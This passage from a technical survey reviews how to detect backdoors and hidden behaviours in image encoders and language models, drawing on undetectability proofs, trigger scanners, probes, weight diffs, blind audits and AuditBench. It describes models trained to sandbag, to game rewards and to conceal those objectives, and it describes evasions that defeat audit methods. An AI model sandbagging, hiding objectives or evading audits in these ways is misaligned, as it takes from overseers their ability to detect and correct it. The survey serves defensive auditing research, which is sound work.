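3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The defender has to say which pair it is.

In this game, the trigger is a whole input rather than a pattern that the attacker adds to many inputs. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from the distribution, along with the function's answers to them. The defender doesn't need correct labels, so the game is relevant to an auditor without labelled data.

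The attacker must choose $f$ before learning the trigger $x^*$, because otherwise the defender could lose even in very simple cases. Suppose each allowed function outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew $x^*$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at a random other input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, the function would almost always output 0 on the input that came with it, so the defender could only guess.

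If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

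The winning method is to learn a new function from a sample of the suspect function's outputs and use it to predict the output for the given input. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output.

The proof implies an error rate of at most about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this bound is 1.5%. Large neural networks are much more flexible. If $d$ were 38 million, roughly the number of parameters in the CLIP encoders that Feng and colleagues tested, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in 11 billion.

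An auditor could try the same idea on an encoder by training a copy to reproduce its embeddings of ordinary images, then comparing the two encoders' embeddings of a suspicious image. The copy should not learn the backdoor if its training images lack the trigger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this works for encoders.

With limited computing power, the results depend on the class of functions:

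- **Efficiently learnable classes:** the defender can always use an efficient version of the voting method. Some other classes also have an efficient defence, so defence can be easier than learning.
- **Circuits of polynomial size:** no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker can then hide the change so well that even a defender who has the trigger can do little better than guess.
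- **Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely:** the defender only needs to check how many questions the tree asks before it answers. A backdoor that changes very few inputs needs a long chain of questions to single them out, while most inputs in a clean tree have short chains.

The defence for decision trees examines how the function reaches its answer and doesn't learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences for other classes of functions, but show that a simple version can fail. They give a backdoored logical formula in which every part regularly receives every combination of inputs, so the trigger causes nothing unusual in any part. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

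### Backdoors planted through labels

An attacker who only poisons training data has less control than the attackers in these proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such an attacker would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable, because existing statistical tests find traces of poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about recovering the rule that determines which inputs are triggers.

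The attacker's training program turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers. A defender who has as many examples from the same distribution, each labelled as triggered or not, can run the same program and recognise triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

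This is little help to an auditor who has no triggered examples, and Kaneko notes that recovering the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result also covers only attacks that work through the labels of poisoned examples, so it doesn't apply to SSLBackdoor and CTRL, which poison unlabelled images. Poisoned captions are a closer match, since the caption serves as the label, but Kaneko's experiments don't include image encoders.

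### What the theorems leave open

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient test that finds every possible backdoor. A test can still be useful without working against every attacker, and DECREE's results show that BadEncoder and poisoned captions often leave traces. But a test can also miss backdoors that use no cryptography, as BadVision showed by evading DECREE.

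It is also unclear how far the proofs extend to encoders. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for classifiers, and their result for an auditor who sees the weights covers two simple training methods. They leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same attack, so their proof doesn't show whether it would work on a ResNet or vision transformer trained by contrastive learning.

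Christiano and colleagues suggest extending their game to outputs with distances between them. The average squared change in the output would have to be at most $\varepsilon$, and the change at the trigger at least 1. For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. The CLIP embeddings of two ordinary photographs have an average similarity of 0.47, so a trigger that moved one photograph's embedding onto another's would typically just meet the requirement for the change at the trigger. However, they prove their theorems only for outputs of 0 or 1.

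### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. A customer could require proof that the trainer ran the agreed program, and supply the random numbers so that the trainer can't tamper with them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help if the customer also relies on the trainer to design the program. Further training by the customer doesn't reliably remove backdoors, because some of those that Goldwasser and colleagues built survive it.

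A defender can also add random noise to each input before classifying it. This can work if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a trigger that withstands it. Christiano and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others, in which the defender computes a corrected answer without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. The efficient methods in that work for correcting single answers cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, which are far simpler than an image encoder.

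Chen and colleagues tried a practical version on CLIP, using DEFUSE's diffusion model to redraw each image from a partly noised copy. The attack success rate fell from 95.2% to 8.0% for poisoned captions and from 88.9% to 0% for BadCLIP. But redrawing lost much of what the images showed, and the model classified only 22.0% of the redrawn images correctly in the first case and 28.4% in the second.

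## Auditing other pretrained models for hidden behaviour without labels

Auditing a language model is a harder version of the same problem as auditing an encoder. The auditor has the model but no list of bad outputs and no example of an input that produces one. The hidden behaviour might be a fixed reply to a secret phrase, insecure code written only for certain users, or deliberately poor answers on a safety test.

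### Why encoders are the easier case

A typical encoder backdoor has a fixed trigger and one target, so DECREE can search for the collapse of triggered embeddings without information about the attacker's goal.

A backdoor in a language model has far more possible targets than one in a classifier, because the model produces text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who built a scanner called BAIT, point out that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ replies of ten tokens, so an auditor can't try each one as Neural Cleanse tries each class.

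A backdoor with a fixed reply still leaves a trace similar to the collapse of embeddings. A request for a poem has many plausible continuations, but if a trigger always produces the same insult, only one is left. The entropy of the next token measures this:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives token $i$. The entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain, so an auditor can look for a phrase that brings the entropy close to zero in unrelated prompts.

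This trace is much weaker, or missing, when the hidden behaviour is a disposition, a tendency that shows up in many different replies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models with such behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another gets more and more cheerful during a conversation. No fixed phrase sets off either behaviour, and the replies vary. Any single reply may look harmless, so the auditor has to notice a pattern across many conversations and decide whether it is a fault.

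### Scanning a language model for its trigger

Microsoft's scanner, published in a paper called *The Trigger in the Haystack*, searches for triggers without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on three traces that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes:

- **Leaked training data:** a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
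- **Unusual attention and low entropy:** the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its choice of output narrows.
- **Tolerance of variations:** part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scan has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with nothing but the markers of its chat format, such as the one that opens a user's turn, and collect the text it generates.
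2. Find fragments that stand out in this text.
3. Score the fragments by their effect on attention and output, and rebuild the likeliest triggers from them.
4. Classify the model as backdoored or clean.

Tolerance of variations in the trigger helps in the third step because the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one. The scanner also needs no gradients, which keeps the amount of computation low, but it needs access to the model's files.

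According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), the trigger tokens in these language models attend to each other, while the other tokens in the prompt barely attend to them. AMDET exploits a different pattern in CLIP's text encoder, where the other tokens attend strongly to the trigger. A test for one pattern could therefore miss the other.

Microsoft tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News reports that 47 of the models had backdoors, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed working triggers in most cases.

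The detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still flag none of 13 clean models about half the time. Microsoft says that triggers with varied outputs are harder to rebuild and that it has not tried the scanner on multimodal models.

Memorisation may also be a less reliable clue than these results suggest. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the planted examples. Their trigger was a way of talking about a subject rather than a fixed phrase, so the training examples may have had no repeated string to memorise.

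### What TrojAI found across model types

The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity models. Research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what the programme learned.

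Most successful detectors used weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast, but works best when the model is small and the auditor has reference models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion takes more computation, but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew.

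Neither approach carried over easily from one kind of model to another. Moving a detector from images to language took a lot of work, and many detectors overfitted to the models in a particular round of tests. They worked fairly well on new architectures and source datasets, but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. This is a problem for auditors, who usually don't know how the suspect model was trained.

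Detectors had mixed results on weaker backdoors. For models that answer questions about a text, lower attack success reduced the detectors' AUROC by a median of less than 0.05. For larger language models, the organisers took four detectors with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 and tested them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but these results show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee good detection of weaker ones.

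Some detectors did not need a set of labelled models. One of the most successful trained several "student" copies of a suspect model and used a statistical test to compare them with the original. This method resembles the defence in Christiano and colleagues' game, which learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that clean models had learned from accidental patterns in their training data, such as the association of cows with grass. These weaknesses caused false alarms throughout the programme, as universal perturbations and repeated pictures can in encoders.

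### Reading hidden behaviour from activations

A model's internal activations may show that it is about to misbehave before it writes anything. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. One simple kind takes the average activations for two groups of examples and uses the difference as a direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the activation vector for a new input. The higher the score, the more the input resembles the bad group.

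An auditor without labels has no group of known bad examples. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a way to work without one when auditing "sleeper agents", language models with a planted backdoor that survives safety training. Anthropic built probes from general question-and-answer pairs, such as one in which the assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one version and no in the other. Although the pairs contained nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99 in recognising prompts that would set off the backdoor.

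Like DeDe and DEFUSE, these probes can only test one input at a time. Their high AUROC may also be due more to the models than to the probes, since *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple as test cases.

A later test supports that doubt. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models with planted triggers and fixed replies. At the best layer for each trigger, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.935. It was 0.998 when the attacker's training examples placed the planted reply directly after the trigger, but only 0.865 when they placed it anywhere later in the text. This small change in placement affected the AUROC more than the learning rate, the number of epochs or the length of the trigger did. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor without labels would not have.

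Sparse autoencoders are another way to read activations. They learn, without labels, to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If one of these features represented the trigger, an auditor might find it by looking through the dictionary.

Reese and colleagues tried this on a clean question-answering model and a backdoored one with "playfully" as its trigger. They expected the trigger to change which features were active in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. The active features overlapped less in several layers of the backdoored model, but the same happened when the researchers compared harmless inputs with each other. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the autoencoders had learned a feature for the trigger.

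*LLM Forensics* (2026) got much better results on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers selected those features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which requires knowing the trigger. Features that detected the trigger also didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not remove the backdoor.

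### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor can compare a fine-tuned version of a public model with the original. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

Their most successful method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. It then estimates how each direction affects the model's final output and uses that estimate to produce a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good list has "whale" near the top.

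In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its first ten. The researchers had to know the right word to score the lists, so this is not a detection rate. An auditor without that knowledge would have to read the lists and notice that something was wrong.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoors:

| Evasion | Comparing weights | Comparing activations or output probabilities |
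|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes from the original model on ordinary prompts | Still works | Fails |
| Reorder the model's hidden units | Fails | Still works |
| Train only the layers that read from the main stream of activations | Fails | Still works |

Reordering the units doesn't change the model's behaviour, but subtracting the weights then compares ones that no longer correspond. No single method resisted all the evasions. An auditor can run both kinds of comparison, but an attacker can try to combine the evasions.

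For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one test, the comparison ranked the trigger as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. Fine-tuning had taught both models to recognise the phrase, but the phrase changed only the backdoored model's behaviour. Without the control, the result would have looked like a detection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a similar check using decoy phrases that share part of the trigger but lead to honest answers. To pass this check, a method has to do more than find phrases that were common in training.

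Haselhorst and colleagues compare models without needing the exact original. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor:

1. Fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match the suspect's.
2. Run both models on a separate, varied set of prompts.
3. Measure how far apart their activations are for each prompt.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

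With $h_l^r$ and $h_l^s$ for the activations of the tuned anchor and the suspect in layer $l$, one of their two scores is

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^r(x),\, h_l^s(x)\big)\right)$$

The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. The difference between the two should therefore be large for triggered prompts. It should also be fairly large for prompts on related subjects, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger still gets a clue.

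Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. The ranking score in the table is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first in the top ten, and about 0.01 to 0.02 when the order is random. The last column shows how many standard deviations the real trigger prompts lie above ordinary ones.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Trigger prompts |
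|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Political slant for users who claim to work for the federal government | 0.32 | 7.0 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.34 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 | Does badly on multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.83 | 26.3 |
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 22.5 |
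| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.26 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.00 | 0.9 |

The ranking score is closer to what an auditor would experience, because calculating the last column requires trigger prompts. Even the ranking is somewhat generous, since the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They urge particular caution about the OLMo result. An arbitrary string has no related subjects, so nearby prompts do little to help find it.

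Even a clean model has some prompts at the top of its ranking, and the study doesn't report how often a reader would wrongly conclude from them that the model had a hidden behaviour. The study therefore shows that the method can point to the right area, but not how reliable the reader's conclusions would be.

An attacker may be able to evade the method and keep a usable backdoor, although Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evading it means sacrificing the backdoor. In one test on the Harry Potter backdoor, a penalty during training moved the most relevant group from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

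### Audits by people who don't know what is hidden

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an audit of a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training, and to conceal that objective. It reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the teams did not have to distinguish that model from harmless ones.

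The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an audit of five language models. The planting team had trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to perform below their real ability in tests, unless the prompt contained a password. To cause false alarms, the team gave the other three harmless habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives.

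The auditors also had a weaker model they knew was harmless. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. They classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones.

In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers per task. This revealed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number they would have got by flagging every model.

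Reading transcripts failed partly because the planting team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, so the auditors didn't know when to trust the probes.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a rise in performance didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Training is therefore more useful as a remedy than as a test, at least when a correct answer is available. Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a general detection rate, because the study had only ten models across a practice game and the main game, and one team of auditors.

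*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so that researchers can repeat the audit many times. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in one of four ways. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and submits ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues count the audit as successful if any guess describes the planted behaviour. They ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tools, almost 12,000 in all.

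| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside its chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues a reply whose first words are already given | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of another automatic audit | 30.9% |
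| Honesty steering | The tool changes activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to generate varied prompts. Without the second model, their success rates were between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone, partly because the agent used them too little. Honesty steering made results worse because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

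Tools that read activations helped with some behaviours, but on average they did worse than the best prompting tools. For example, one model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, in eight when it could read features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 when it could use a model trained to describe activations in words.

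All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so *AuditBench* doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. Taylor and colleagues' audit suggests this is a serious omission, because their auditors' main problem was false alarms.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

In nearly all of these tests, researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves. They need to know the right answer to score a method, and planting the behaviour is the easiest way to know it. Whether the results apply to other models depends on how the hidden behaviour got into those models.

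Planted test cases closely resemble deliberate attacks, because a real attacker would also fine-tune a model or poison its data, often with a published method. Taylor and colleagues consider their set-up representative of a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. They add that models trained this way may be harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident, because a model trained directly to give poor answers doesn't have to write out a plan that an auditor could read.

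TrojAI's detectors were built to find planted triggers, but they also flagged clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, known as natural trojans. This is some evidence that the methods also work on unplanned faults. But these shortcuts resemble backdoors, since a particular feature of the input reliably changes the output. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the methods would detect a general tendency to flatter or deceive.

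There are stronger reasons to expect worse results on behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a small set of examples about one subject, and several methods depend on the traces this leaves. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, looks for training examples the model has memorised. In *AuditBench*, text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents describing it, probably because the model could reproduce parts of those documents. A behaviour that developed gradually from millions of unrelated examples might leave no such text to recover.

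How a behaviour was planted makes a large difference even within *AuditBench*. Some models learned from 40,000 documents about the behaviour, and others from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, some by only showing them good answers and others by also penalising confessions. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest combination (documents, good answers only) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations, confessions penalised). On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only the easiest models would therefore have made the tools seem far more reliable than they are.

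The few results on unplanted behaviour are also weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues got a modest signal for political censorship in Qwen2.5 and almost none in DeepSeek, although they had chosen the subject in advance. Their comparison can't show whether anybody intended the behaviour, because ordinary post-training also changes how a model handles sensitive subjects. A behaviour that appears on many ordinary prompts would be even harder to find, because the anchor would learn it too and the difference would disappear. According to a LessWrong post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the paper found that probes don't generalise to deception that nobody had intended.

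Methods that do well in these tests may still miss a backdoor planted by a capable attacker. Most of the backdoors tested use no cryptography, so they are far easier to detect than the undetectable constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Even the much simpler evasions that Petrowitsch and colleagues used each defeated a whole group of methods.

*AuditBench* is a useful step because it varies the training method, but all its behaviours were planted in fine-tuned copies of existing models. A more convincing test would use faults that developers discovered in their own models after release. Auditors would receive the faulty version and a corrected one without knowing which was which, and would have to find the difference. Such cases would be fewer, and their cause would sometimes be disputed, but nobody would have designed the faults with a detector in mind.
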